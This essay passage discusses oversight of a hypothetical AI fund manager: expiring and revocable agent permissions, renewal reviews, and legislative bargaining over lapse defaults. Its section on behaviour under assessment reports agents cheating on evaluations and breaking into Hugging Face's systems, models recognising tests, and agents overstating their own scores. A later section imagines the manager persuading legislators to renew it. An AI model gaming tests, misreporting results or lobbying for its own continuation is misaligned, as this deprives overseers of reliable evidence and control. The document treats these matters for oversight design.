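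## Expiring permissions for AI agents

A law can end an AI manager's authority on a set date, but the AI can still trade after that date if its access to the fund's accounts still works. Someone has to switch the access off, or it has to expire automatically. Automatic expiry is already common in software. For example, an app that reads a person's calendar usually does so with a token, a digital pass that works for a limited time. In 2026, researchers proposed many ways to give similar passes to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by operating other software.

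An expiry date in software depends on a gateway, a program that sits between the agent and whatever it is trying to change. *AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a typical design, in which each token carries a digital signature that reveals any alteration. Before every action, the gateway checks that the token has not expired or been revoked, and that it covers this agent and this action. An agent whose token has expired can still decide to sell a share, but the gateway blocks the order. A fund would probably want the gateway at its broker or at the bank that holds its securities, because a trade cannot go through without them.

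### What a permission contains

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, divides a permission into four parts. For an AI that trades shares, they might be:

- a resource: the fund's listed European shares
- an operation: buying and selling
- a set of limits: no order above $5 million, and no more than 1 percent of the portfolio in a day
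- a lifetime: 30 days

Tighter limits make sense where mistakes are hard to undo. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal, lists executed trades among the irreversible acts that need stricter controls. Permissions for actions that are harder to undo can also expire sooner. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) limits an agent's permission to read data to 60 minutes and its permission to change data to 20. When the time is up, the system that issued the permission withdraws it, whether or not the agent cooperates.

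An AI manager would probably delegate some of its work to sub-agents, other AI systems that might each handle one market. In Tallam's design, a sub-agent can receive only permissions held by its parent, the agent that delegates to it, and those permissions cannot outlast the parent's. If the parent has a set of permissions *K* that ends at time *e*, the sub-agent's set *K′* and end time *e′* must satisfy *K′* ⊆ *K* and *e′* ≤ *e*. In a chain of sub-agents, the last agent can do only what every agent above it may do, and only until the earliest end time in the chain.

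The rule has to compare end times, not durations. A one-hour permission issued ten minutes before the 30-day one ends would outlast it by 50 minutes. Tallam's software avoids this by rechecking every permission in the chain at each action.

Tallam also forbids permissions without an end date. A controller must therefore renew any long-lasting authority at intervals, and each renewal leaves a record. A government reviewing an AI manager could read these records to see who had extended its authority, when and on what terms.

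*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates long-term authority from the power to act. The owner signs a standing delegation that has a fixed end date and can only be used to issue short permissions for each round of work. Each permission uses the latest version of the owner's rules. If a ministry banned tobacco shares, the ban would apply from the next round, without a new vote on the mandate.

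### A four-year mandate and a one-hour permission

Suppose parliament gives an AI manager a mandate from noon on 1 July 2027 to noon on 1 July 2031. The finance ministry grants it permission to trade for 30 days at a time, and the AI gives its sub-agents one-hour permissions. The effect of a missed renewal depends on the level at which it happens.

| What nobody renews | What stops, and when | What continues |
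|---|---|---|
| A one-hour permission that ends at 10:00 | That sub-agent's trading, at 10:00 | All other trading; the AI can issue a new permission at any time |
| The 30-day permission, which ends at noon | All trading by the AI and its sub-agents at noon, including under one-hour permissions issued at 11:30 | The legal mandate; the ministry can grant a new permission that afternoon |
| The four-year mandate | The AI's legal authority at noon on 1 July 2031, and its trading too if the software has the same end date | The fund's ownership of its assets, and its debts and contracts |

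The 30-day permission is the most likely to lapse by accident. A four-year mandate requires 49 grants, the last for 21 days, so the ministry has to remember 48 renewals. If it had a 1 percent chance of missing each one, it would have a 38 percent chance of missing at least one. A few hours without trading would cost most funds little, and the ministry could reduce the risk by renewing several days early.

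A lapse of the mandate is more serious, and software may not detect it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current technical systems can establish that an agent had permission to act, but not whether anyone validly granted the legal authority behind it. An ordinary 30-day permission issued on 10 June 2031 would outlast the mandate by nine days, accidentally letting the manager keep acting without legal authority. Conversely, if Parliament renewed the mandate in time but nobody entered the new date, the gateway would stop a manager that had full legal authority.

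Short lifetimes also help when the ministry wants to dismiss the AI before its permission ends. *Provable Authority* (2026) explains that a permission may have been revoked even if its signature is valid and its date has not passed. The gateway therefore has to check an up-to-date record of revocations. If it loses contact with that record at 10:10, a sub-agent with a one-hour permission issued at 10:00 can trade for another 50 minutes at most, as long as it cannot get a new one. Another approach, which *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) attributes to earlier work, requires the parent to keep sending proof that it is still active. If the proofs stop, the permissions below it lapse after a short, known delay.

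### Permissions that go stale before they expire

An end date is a guess about how long a permission will remain appropriate. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) uses the term "authorization decay" for authority that was valid when granted but has since become outdated or excessive. For example, an agent may have finished its task while its token is valid for another week.

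*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) applies the idea to trading. Suppose tests have shown an agent to be reliable in calm markets, and then prices start to swing wildly. The agent is the same and its permission has not expired, but the tests are no longer a good reason to trust it. In Shajari's prototype, the agent could at first place live orders of up to $10,000 by itself. When the market entered a state the tests had not covered, the software only let the agent propose orders of up to $1,000 for a person to approve. The agent's authority returned when the market calmed down.

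Some orders might be waiting in a queue when the agent's authority shrinks. Shajari's software therefore gives the agent's authority a new version number whenever it changes. Each order carries the version number that was current when the agent created it, and the gateway rejects any order with an outdated number.

The evidence does not settle how strict the software should be. In Shajari's experiment, a cautious policy ended live trading, while a more tolerant one allowed live orders of up to $5,000 given the same market and test results. A public fund's mandate should specify how strict the software is. But a cautious policy would stop the manager from trading just after a crash, when a fund that keeps 70 percent of its money in equities may need to buy shares.

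A permission can be out of date even if no one has revoked it. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) reports that software checking only for revocation passed every test in which someone revoked a permission but failed every test in which the data had changed since the approval.

The AI may also change, since its supplier would probably replace the underlying model several times over four years, perhaps under the same product name. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) ties a permission to a measurement of the system taken when the permission was granted, which would let a gateway detect a replacement. A fund could also make the permission depend on the AI's behaviour. If the permission for AIEQ's sub-adviser had ended when yearly turnover passed 300 percent, the fund's trustees would have had to look at the model by September 2021, eighteen months before they renewed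 the contract without mentioning turnover.

Such conditions are still rare. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, note that the contents of ordinary tokens stay fixed once issued, and propose permissions with conditions that the software checks at each use. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents that keep information between tasks, found only a few recent works directly about permissions. These offer ways to grant and check permissions but almost none to revoke them dynamically or let them age.

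### Approvals that become automatic

Asking a person for approval more often can address stale authority, but only if the person can keep up with the requests. An official who had to approve every one-hour permission for ten sub-agents working around the clock would receive 240 requests a day and would soon stop reading them.

Users of today's AI agents often approve requests without reading them carefully. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they chose "Always Allow" simply to get rid of the prompts, and only three read them carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. Another 31 involved prompts that showed a command but not its effects. The study of 16 people is small,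 and an official with legal duties would presumably take more care than an ordinary user. Still, repeated approval is poor evidence of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests it may reflect habit, fatigue or a wish to get on with the work.

Developers mostly respond to frequent permission requests by having agents ask less often. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the AI company Anthropic reports that its coding agent shows 84 percent fewer prompts when it works in a sandbox, a closed area where it can act freely without affecting anything outside. The paper warns that this is safe only if the sandbox's boundaries are set correctly. A fund could similarly let the AI issue one-hour permissions within narrow limits, with an official approving only the 30-day permission and any trade outside those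 limits.

The official would then make 49 decisions in four years, which is manageable. But infrequent requests do not guarantee attention either. Morgan Stanley's directors had to approve the Malaysian sub-adviser only once a year, and they did so about ten times without finding out that it did almost nothing. An official who sees the same one-page request every month is likely to sign it. Listing what has changed since last month would at least give the official something to question.

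### Withdrawing authority from a chain of agents

A permission can expire with only a working clock, but revoking it requires a message to reach every agent and system that relied on it. Revocation becomes difficult when agents share helpers. Suppose an equity agent and a bond agent use the same currency agent, and the fund withdraws the equity agent's right to use it. The currency agent should stop working for the equity agent but continue working for the bond agent.

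Under *InterSAGE* (2026), revoking a permission also ends every permission below it, which would be too broad here. Revoking permissions only on the fund's own computers could be too narrow, because it would miss any agent at another company to which the currency agent had passed work. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) proposes that an agent should lose its authority if and only if every path from the original grant to that agent runs through the withdrawn permission.

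The fund has to apply this rule to all withdrawals together. If it withdrew the right to use the currency agent from both the equity agent and the bond agent, a program that checked each withdrawal separately would find another valid path both times and leave the currency agent running. In replays of recorded agent workflows, Liu and colleagues' method preserved all 320 shared agents that would have stopped if everything below a withdrawn permission had been revoked. The method does not address how quickly a revocation spreads, which matters a great deal in trading.

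Even a revocation that reaches every agent may come too late for work already under way. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that places a job in another company's queue. The agent's owner then cancels the task, revokes the token and confirms that the program has closed, but the other company still carries out the job. Zhu and Wang propose a fence, which is a check at the point where the action takes effect. In their tests, the late job went through in all three runs without a fence and failed in both runs that combined a fence with withdrawing authority.

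Zhu and Wang's system reports that authority has ended only when every registered system has accounted for its outstanding work. If any information is missing, it reports "indeterminate". A minister would need to know which result the system gave before telling parliament that the AI had stopped trading.

### How much of this exists

Expiring tokens are widely used, so a government could already put an end date on an AI manager's trading access. The more elaborate proposals are at an early stage, and none of the tests below involved real money.

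| Proposal | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tallam | A program that applied the inheritance rule correctly to 5,000 random chains, usually in 5 to 15 microseconds per decision | A test with live agents |
| Shajari | A prototype that passed 48 tests of its trading rules | A real broker; the prototype used a simulated one |
| Liu and colleagues | Replays of 500 workflow runs, from 25 cases repeated 20 times | A way to spread revocations quickly |
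| Zhu and Wang | A small test suite with 17 expected results, all of which occurred | Tests with outside service providers |
| Ibrahim and Li | Mathematical proofs and speed tests on synthetic data | A test on an organisation's real permissions |
| *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* | A design and a plan for testing it | Results |
| Blycha and colleagues | A legal and technical design | Empirical testing |
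| Tomašev and colleagues | A framework on paper | A working system |

Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and set three basic requirements: that every important action by an agent can be traced to a person, stays within what that person delegated, and is open to challenge afterwards. They found that few documented deployments reliably meet all three.

### What expiry cannot reach

When an AI manager's permission ends, the fund still holds everything the AI bought. Ordinary shares can sit untouched for a while, but other positions need attention. If the AI has bet on a price with borrowed money and the price moves the wrong way, the broker may demand more cash the next day. Without permission, the AI can't make new bets, but it also can't pay the broker or close the existing bet. The lapse default determines who does this instead.

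Contracts that an agent has signed also remain in force after its permission expires. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) includes a test in which one agent loses its permission and another replaces it while a commitment made by the old agent is still active. To pass, the system must block the new agent until it receives its own permission, and must keep the old commitment visible. A new fund manager therefore needs a full list of what its predecessor promised, and cannot simply take over the predecessor's access.

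Some actions cannot be undone. If the AI voted the fund's shares in favour of a merger that went ahead, ending the AI's authority a week later would not separate the companies. The fund could buy back shares that the AI had sold, but only at the new price. This is a reason to check irreversible actions before they happen. Tallam proposes such a check for bank payments, which would need a person's explicit approval.

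Expiring permissions are least effective when an agent exerts influence through people. In Shajari's prototype, an agent that has lost the right to trade can still analyse securities and recommend orders. Staff who have followed its recommendations for years may well keep following them, much as AIEQ still follows EquBot's index although EquBot is no longer its sub-adviser. The gateway would let their orders through because the staff have valid permissions to trade.

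## Judging an AI manager at renewal

When an AI manager's permissions expire, someone has to decide whether to renew them. Reviewers can study its record and ask it questions, as they would with a human manager, and they can also run experiments on it. However, the system they test may differ from the one that produced the record. Most recent evidence concerns large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, so it is a weaker guide to more specialised systems.

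### A manager that changes during its term

*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested 21 language models as traders in autumn 2025. Two similar studies from November 2026, described below, used none of the 21, and most of the models they tested were newer. If a supplier replaced its model every six months, a four-year term would cover eight systems. At renewal, legislators who had approved the first system would decide whether to keep the eighth based on returns earned by all eight.

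A government could end the manager's authority whenever the model changed, much as American law ends an adviser's contract when it passes to another firm. Dykstra (2026) supports part of this idea in *Accountable partial understanding*, a paper on software security. Dykstra argues that people can responsibly rely on a system they only partly understand, but only if someone updates the evidence about it as it changes. Tests of the old model are weak evidence about the new one until someone has compared the two.

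Holding eight votes in four years would give legislators eight chances to demand concessions in return for their support, and they would probably stop reading the evidence. The supplier might also keep a model with known faults rather than replace it and face another vote.

A rule about models would also miss changes to the software around them, which can matter more. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis et al., 2026) studied two platforms where people let language models trade cryptocurrency. On one, the user's risk setting strongly influenced how much the agents borrowed. The agents also saw a list of the three fastest-rising assets and bought the third about 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not listed. *When Agents Trade* (2025) likewise found that an agent's design affected results more than its model did.

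Sometimes the model matters a great deal. Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki (2026), in *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*, gave agents the same instructions and disguised futures market data. Agents running Claude Opus 5.5 earned an average of 20.2 percent in virtual money, while those running GPT-5.6 Sol earned 2.2 percent. Half of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents never placed a stake. A fund that switched from Claude Opus 5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol might find that its manager had stopped investing.

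A change in behaviour is therefore a better trigger for early renewal than a change of model. The fund could run a fixed set of cases after any change to the model, its instructions or its software, and bring the renewal forward only if the decisions changed materially. The cases should also test what the system remembers. One of Barton and colleagues' agents opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its user had deleted, and still cited that strategy three weeks later. An AI manager could keep following a mandate that parliament had changed.

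### Rerunning the same cases

Reviewers can come close to rerunning an AI manager's past year with one fact changed, which is impossible with a human manager. Barton and colleagues recorded 416 situations that their agents had faced, gave them to three models, and measured each model's regret, the gap between its results and the best achievable ones. The three averages were between 2.63 and 2.64 percentage points, a difference much smaller than the margin of error.

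In a second test, the models faced each of 280 cases three times and had to make a trade each time. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35 percent of cases, and two Qwen models did so in roughly 90 to 95 percent. The changed choices performed about as well as the others, so inconsistency did not indicate bad investing. But a reviewer who examined a single decision would learn little about what the system usually does. Repeating the test is cheap. Running the full set of 416 situations cost $8.25 with one of the Qwen models and $203.61 with Claude Fable 5.

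Reviewers can also test whether a manager's reasons are any good. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) had six models trade in replays of the American stock market in 2020, 2022 and 2026. In one set of runs, the agents gave news as the reason for 29 percent of their decisions. When Wang repeated those runs without news, the average return changed by 0.3 percentage points, well within the margin of error. Giving the agents news about the wrong companies did no clear harm either. Acting on the news had not improved the results, although someone who read only the explanations might have found them sensible.

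Wang's agents were better at following rules. When Wang added an instruction to hold 30 percent cash in uncertain or falling markets, one model cut the share it held in stocks by about 30 percentage points. A reviewer could therefore test fairly quickly whether an AI keeps to its mandate.

Testing for skill takes longer, even with unlimited reruns. Two of Wang's runs that differed only in the random seed, the number that starts the software's random choices, ended 5.2 points apart on average. Averaging many runs reduces this source of luck, but every run faces the same market. If *m* is the variability due to the market and *r* the variability between runs, the uncertainty in the average of *n* runs is:

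√(*m*² + *r*²/*n*)

Wang's gap implies that *r* is about 4.6 points, if the runs follow a normal distribution. If *m* were 5 points, the uncertainty would be 6.8 points after one run and 5.1 after 25, and it would never fall below 5 however many runs were added. Reruns show what the AI tends to do, but the fund still needs many years of market results to tell skill from luck.

A government could also let rival systems trade imaginary money at real prices alongside the manager. This would make the comparison fairer because all of them would face the same market conditions. However, a large fund pushes prices up as it buys, and imaginary trades don't, so a rival's results would look better than those it could have achieved with the fund's money. With many rivals, part of the best one's lead would also come from luck, as it would for the best of Norges Bank's 292 mandates.

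### What the model remembers

Reviewers would especially like to know how an AI manager would handle a crash, but the model may have learned about past crashes in training. ThinkAdvisor (2026) gives the example of March 2020. Today's models were trained on accounts of that month's crash, so their answers about how they would have invested during it are not real forecasts.

Wang tested GPT-5.6 Luna's recall of past share movements by asking it how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for always guessing the more common direction. For periods after its training data ended, its guesses had no clear relation to what happened.

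A supplier's stated end date for the training data is only a rough guide to what a model knows. *FINCOSMOS* (2026) cites research in which models' knowledge ended months before the reported date, while *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) describes models that knew about later events. *FinCutBench* (2026) estimates where a model's knowledge ends by asking it about financial facts from each month. A fund could run such a test itself instead of relying on the supplier.

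Testers can also hide company names and dates. *AI cannot pick stocks* (Klement, 2026) describes a test of this kind that a team at Tsinghua University ran on Chinese shares from the start of 2024 to April 2026. One Qwen model gained 85.3 percent while the index gained 36.9 percent, and a Kimi model lost 24.2 percent. But Wang reports that the team traced most of the agents' returns to movements in the whole market and in particular types of share. Even with disguised data, a high return may not come from choosing good companies.

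Besides memory, mistimed news can leak future information into a test. If a company publishes news at 16:05 and the software matches news to prices by date, an agent can trade on it at the 16:00 closing price. Wang tested a simple rule that bought shares after good headlines and bet against them after bad ones. It appeared to earn 0.32 percent per trade with news matched by date, but lost 0.07 percent with the correct times. A supplier could easily make this mistake in good faith.

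Replacing the model makes a fair test harder, because the newest model always has the shortest period of market history after its training data ends. It also has no live trading record for the days its predecessor faced. The fund could run the successor on paper alongside the current manager for six months before switching. That is long enough to compare their costs and risk-taking, but too short to compare their skill.

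### Live trading tests in 2025 and 2026

Live tests avoid the memory problem because the future prices do not exist yet. Most have been short, and most results have been poor. The table covers Yu and colleagues' test, Barton and colleagues' two platforms and the Alpha Arena contest, as reported in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. It also includes two favourable results, from *Fin-Analyst at FinMMEval 2026 Task 3* (2026) and Jia, Yu and colleagues' *Inside the Trading Loop* (2026).

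| Test | Length | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, US shares | 50 trading days to 24 October 2025 | 21 models | Gains of 1.8% to 6.3% |
| Yu and colleagues, bets on events | The same 50 days | The same 21 models | 17 lost money; results from −57.6% to +20.5% |
| Alpha Arena | Under three weeks, to 3 November 2025 | Six models with $10,000 each | Four lost money; results from −59% to +22% |
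| Barton and colleagues, first platform | 21 days to 18 March 2026 | 3,505 accounts with real money | 16% finished in profit |
| Barton and colleagues, second platform | 69 days to 15 August 2026 | 500 to 599 agents, mostly on paper | 41% of recent trades made money, compared with 50% for human traders |
| *Fin-Analyst at FinMMEval 2026 Task 3* | 11 May to 26 June 2026 | One system trading Tesla shares | +13.5%, while the shares lost 14.7% |
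| Jia and colleagues | 11 March to 28 August 2026 | One paper account | +34.5%, compared with 14.4% for an S&P 500 fund |

Most models in Yu and colleagues' test earned less on US shares than the S&P 500, which rose about 5 percent over the same weeks. *AI-Trader* (2025), a live test in US shares, Chinese shares and cryptocurrency, found poor returns and weak risk management in most agents. In Yu and colleagues' test, a model's general ability, as measured by its score on LMArena, a public ranking of chatbots, had almost no correlation with its return on shares (0.05). HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* also found that the best reasoners were not necessarily the best currency traders. A government should therefore not assume that a more capable successor will invest better.

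The two favourable results are weak evidence of AI skill. Jia and colleagues' account ran on fixed fallback rules, so we can learn little from its gains about a language model's judgement. The account's largest fall was also deeper than the index fund's. The Fin-Analyst system traded one company's shares for less than seven weeks. Its developers saw rankings reverse between two dates and warn against relying on the rankings from either date.

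Newer models have done better in some respects. In one part of Bencsik and colleagues' study, 98 percent of the Claude models' valid runs made useful predictions in all four test years. But no agent in their controlled trading experiments beat the platform's benchmark model, which would have earned about 28 percent, compared with 20 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. In Wang's replay of January to November 2026, a simple rule that followed price trends gained 19 percent, while no language model averaged more than 8.1 percent. Stronger models have come out since, so these results may soon be out of date. For now, a government has little reason to expect a language model to beat a cheap index fund.

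The tests are more informative about risk than about returns. In Wang's replay of 2020, the agents had 69 percent of their money in shares at the market's peak in February, 14 percent at its low in March and only 42 percent at the end of June, after most of the recovery. On Barton and colleagues' second platform, agents typically borrowed just as heavily in volatile markets as in calm ones. A reviewer could notice either habit long before the returns were conclusive, and a mandate that fixed the percentage held in equities would largely prevent agents from selling in a crash and buying back late.

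### Behaviour under assessment

A test is a good guide to later behaviour only if the AI behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish tests from real use, and found that they often could. Given one example of each, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. A model that can recognise a test could behave differently during it, though this result does not show that the models did.

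Some agents put great effort into improving their scores. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents shared ways to cheat and about 700 joined the attack.

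In their written reasoning, the agents most often said they joined to learn how the test scored them. They tried to make cheating look legitimate to the automatic scorer, but rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. That distinction would not help a fund much if it renewed its manager based on a score.

The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all its capability tests, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. CyberScoop reports that more capable models were no more likely to cheat, and that the institute's researchers attributed the cheating to training methods. A fund therefore could not assume that a newer model would cheat less than the old one, so it would need to repeat such tests after every replacement.

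An investment manager could raise its score without breaking a rule. Suppose it sells insurance against market crashes, which earns the fund an extra half point in an ordinary year but loses 15 points in one year out of 20. The strategy costs the fund almost 0.3 points a year on average, yet it looks successful in about four out of five four-year terms. An AI could learn this strategy by itself, without intending to deceive anyone, if the supplier trained it to maximise four-year returns on data that contained few crashes.

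An AI's account of its own results can also be wrong without any deception. Bencsik and colleagues' agents reported a score for their own predictions in 162 valid runs, and in 39 of those they greatly overstated it. In most of the 39, the agents had checked their predictions on randomly chosen days that closely resembled the days they had learned from. Reviewers should therefore calculate the results themselves from the trading records.

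### Persuading those who decide

An AI manager might influence its renewal by making a good argument to each voter or legislator who decides on it. It would not need to restrict credit, as Biddle did to put pressure on Congress.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers, even when the experts chose their topics, prepared in advance and could win £1,000. In one experiment, AI was about three times as effective as canvassers at raising real donations for a children's charity.

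These experiments tested direct conversations with chatbots. Few citizens would start such a conversation about their national fund, so an AI manager probably could not easily change public opinion this way.

A more serious risk is that the manager persuades a few legislators. It might answer committee members' questions about its own record, in private and at any length. It would know far more about the fund than they did, and Hackenburg and colleagues traced the AI's persuasive advantage to how quickly it supplied large amounts of information. Legislators have party positions and advisers, so they may be harder to persuade than volunteers in an experiment, but in a close vote the manager would only have to persuade a few of them.

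The same experiments suggest a partial remedy. After coaching, human experts could match an AI that was limited to human writing speed and message length. A legislature could put similar limits on the manager's evidence, publish all of it and give critics equal time. These rules would also have to cover the manager's supplier, which might run a popular chatbot.

### Who could review an AI manager

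Legislators already oversee agencies that know more than they do. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) describes how American administrative law makes this possible. Judges who cannot tell whether an agency made the best decision can still check whether it considered the evidence and gave its true reasons, not better ones invented afterwards. The public can also comment on many proposed rules. Caputo suggests similar requirements for AI systems that take on governance tasks, and would reserve some important decisions for people.

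Reviewers of an AI manager could use the same approach without being better investors than the AI. They might be able to read its reasoning as well as its decisions. The METR investigators received about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the agents' reasoning, and took no payment from OpenAI. But they depended on OpenAI for access, and their agreement excluded several subjects, such as whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked. A government could avoid these limits by requiring full access for reviewers in the supplier's contract.

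The volume of records is a strong argument for having other AI systems review them. The agents on Barton and colleagues' second platform completed 231,638 rounds of decisions in ten weeks. A person who spent five minutes reviewing each round would need more than ten years of full-time work. AI review has also proved useful in practice. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), AI review of GPT-5's reasoning found many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

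AI reviewers may share the manager's blind spots, however, especially if they run on the same model. The daily results of Bencsik and colleagues' Claude Opus 5.5 agents had a correlation of 0.81 in one experiment. If *n* agents have an average correlation of *ρ*, they carry as much information as this many independent ones:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Eight agents with a correlation of 0.81 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. That correlation comes from trading, and reviewers might agree less often, but eight copies of one model would still be a poor substitute for eight independent reviewers. Reviewers from different suppliers would probably help, though rival suppliers would have a commercial reason to want the manager to fail.

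AI reviewers also raise false alarms. *FINCOSMOS* cites research in which language models flagged sound tests of trading strategies as rigged, and it uses ordinary programs for its own checks. Dykstra adds that AI explanations sound about equally confident whether or not they are well founded, and that outsiders can steer an AI by influencing what it reads. An AI reviewer reads the manager's reports, so the manager might influence its verdict. Nobody is accountable for an AI's approval unless a person has taken responsibility for it.

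These weaknesses are reasons to limit what AI reviewers do, but not to exclude them. Ordinary programs can recalculate returns and check trades against the mandate. AI systems can search the remaining records for anything suspicious, and named officials can investigate what the systems flag and sign the report.

The officials could test the AI reviewers by planting known breaches in the records and counting how many they catch. Wang used the same method to test a program that looks for leaks of future information. The program caught all 48 planted leaks when it checked the days on which the agents made decisions, but it missed every one-day leak in the 2026 data when it checked on a fixed schedule.

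## Designing a renewal rule for an AI fund manager

A review of an AI manager is useful only if legislators are free to act on it. That freedom depends mostly on the lapse default, the rule for what happens if the manager is not renewed. If a lapse would do great harm, legislators will renew even a bad manager. A government has to write the lapse default years before the first renewal.

### What a blocked renewal is worth

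In the 1970s, 22 American states held referendums on local school taxes and budgets. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled such votes as take-it-or-leave-it offers. A school superintendent proposes a budget, and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, the district gets a fallback budget set by law. The superintendent wants the largest budget that a majority will accept.

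Suppose the deciding voter would like to spend $10 million and minds overspending exactly as much as underspending. If the fallback is $8 million, this voter will accept anything up to $12 million. If the fallback is zero, the voter will accept up to $20 million, because that is no worse than having no schools. In general, if the voter wants *m* and the fallback is a lower sum *r*, the superintendent can get:

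2*m* − *r*

A lower fallback therefore leads to a higher budget. Oddly, this means most voters can be better off if the district is allowed to raise some tax without asking them.

The model assumes a single vote in which everyone takes part and the superintendent knows what voters want. A district that could vote again a month later would have less to fear from rejecting the first offer. But some evidence from Oregon, where the fallback in many districts was zero, supports the main prediction. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" rule guaranteed each district at least its previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, found that the rule sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

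The same reasoning applies to a committee chair who can keep an AI manager's renewal from a vote. Suppose the AI runs a fund of $1,000 billion that pays citizens $40 billion a year. If a lapse costs everyone else *c* a year and the chair can block the renewal for *t* years, the chair can demand concessions worth up to:

*L* = *c* × *t*

How much leverage a chair gains by blocking renewal depends on what happens to the fund after a lapse. If the money moves into an index fund at a cost of $3 billion a year, blocking renewal for six months puts $1.5 billion at risk. If payments to citizens stop instead, the same delay puts $20 billion at risk, giving the chair about 13 times as much leverage with the same powers.

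The chair would rarely get the full amount, because a lapse would also hurt the chair, for instance by angering voters. If the chair values avoiding that harm at *b*, and the two sides split the gain from a deal equally, the concession is (*L* − *b*)/2. If *b* is $1 billion, the chair gets $250 million under the index default and $9.5 billion if payments would stop. Missed payments would probably make voters angrier, but even if that raised *b* to $10 billion, the chair would still get $5 billion.

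The $3 billion figure is probably too high. It is 0.3 percent of the fund, while Norway's manager has beaten its benchmark by only 0.12 percentage points a year on average over the past twenty years. An AI that did equally well would earn the fund an extra $1.2 billion a year, so a lapse would cost that much plus the trading needed to switch. If the AI did no better than the index, a lapse might save money, so someone who can block renewal has the most leverage when the manager is good.

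The $20 billion would not be lost either, because it would stay in the fund. If the legislature paid all the arrears after six months, citizens would have waited three months on average. At an interest rate of 10 percent a year, the delay would cost them about $500 million, which is less than the loss under the index default. But a family that needed the money for rent could suffer much more, and legislators would hear from such families every day, so the political threat is probably much closer to $20 billion than to $500 million.

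### A harsh default or a mild one

A harsh default rewards whoever blocks renewal, but it also protects the manager. If payments stopped when renewal failed, legislators who disliked the AI's record could hardly refuse to renew it. Its supplier would know this and might ask for a higher fee or a wider mandate shortly before the deadline.

Romer and Rosenthal raised this possibility themselves when they discussed a sunset bill, before Congress in 1976, that would have required Congress to reauthorize federal programs at least every five years. They suggested that the threat of a zero budget could strengthen agencies whose programs a majority wanted to keep. They thought this especially likely if the reviews swamped the committees or a crisis distracted them.

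Under the index default, legislators lose little by refusing renewal, so the AI's supplier has to take that possibility seriously. But they also lose little by ignoring the renewal. Adler and Walker (2020), in *Delegation and Time*, give an example from the early 1990s, when several environmental laws were due for renewal. Reforms had support in both parties, but House leaders and most large environmental groups opposed them. The opponents shelved the bills because nothing would happen if the authorizations stayed expired. In an essay for The Regulatory Review, Adler and Walker add that Congress spent more than $300 billion on 971 expired authorizations in fiscal year 2019.

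Adler and Walker, both law professors, would have a lapse in authorization hurt several opposing groups without causing a catastrophe. For example, if the Clean Air Act's authorization lapsed, existing rules would remain in force, but the Environmental Protection Agency could not issue new rules or permits. Companies want the permits and environmental groups want the rules, so both would press Congress to act. Under the bargaining model, however, the harm to both groups would also let a legislator who blocked renewal demand more. In another of their examples, a lapse would stop the government from issuing both deportation orders and work permits to people already in the country. A legislator who blocked that renewal could use the threat to those people's jobs to seek concessions.

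Most of the 971 expired authorizations changed little because Congress kept paying, but an index default would end the AI's authority. If nobody reviewed the AI, citizens would get a cheap index fund rather than an unsupervised AI. The supplier would lose its fee, so it would have good reason to ask for a vote. The law could strengthen that incentive by stopping the fee on the day of the lapse and letting public officials run the transfer.

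Legislators could still renew the AI without looking at its record. A law could require an independent body to publish a report six months before the deadline and require legislators to hold a recorded vote. A report is easy to ignore, as Norway's finance ministry showed when it left property outside the benchmark in 2022. Members would find a recorded vote harder to avoid, because each has to take a position that opponents can use later. But the vote would not make anyone read the report, as Alabama's three-hour session suggests.

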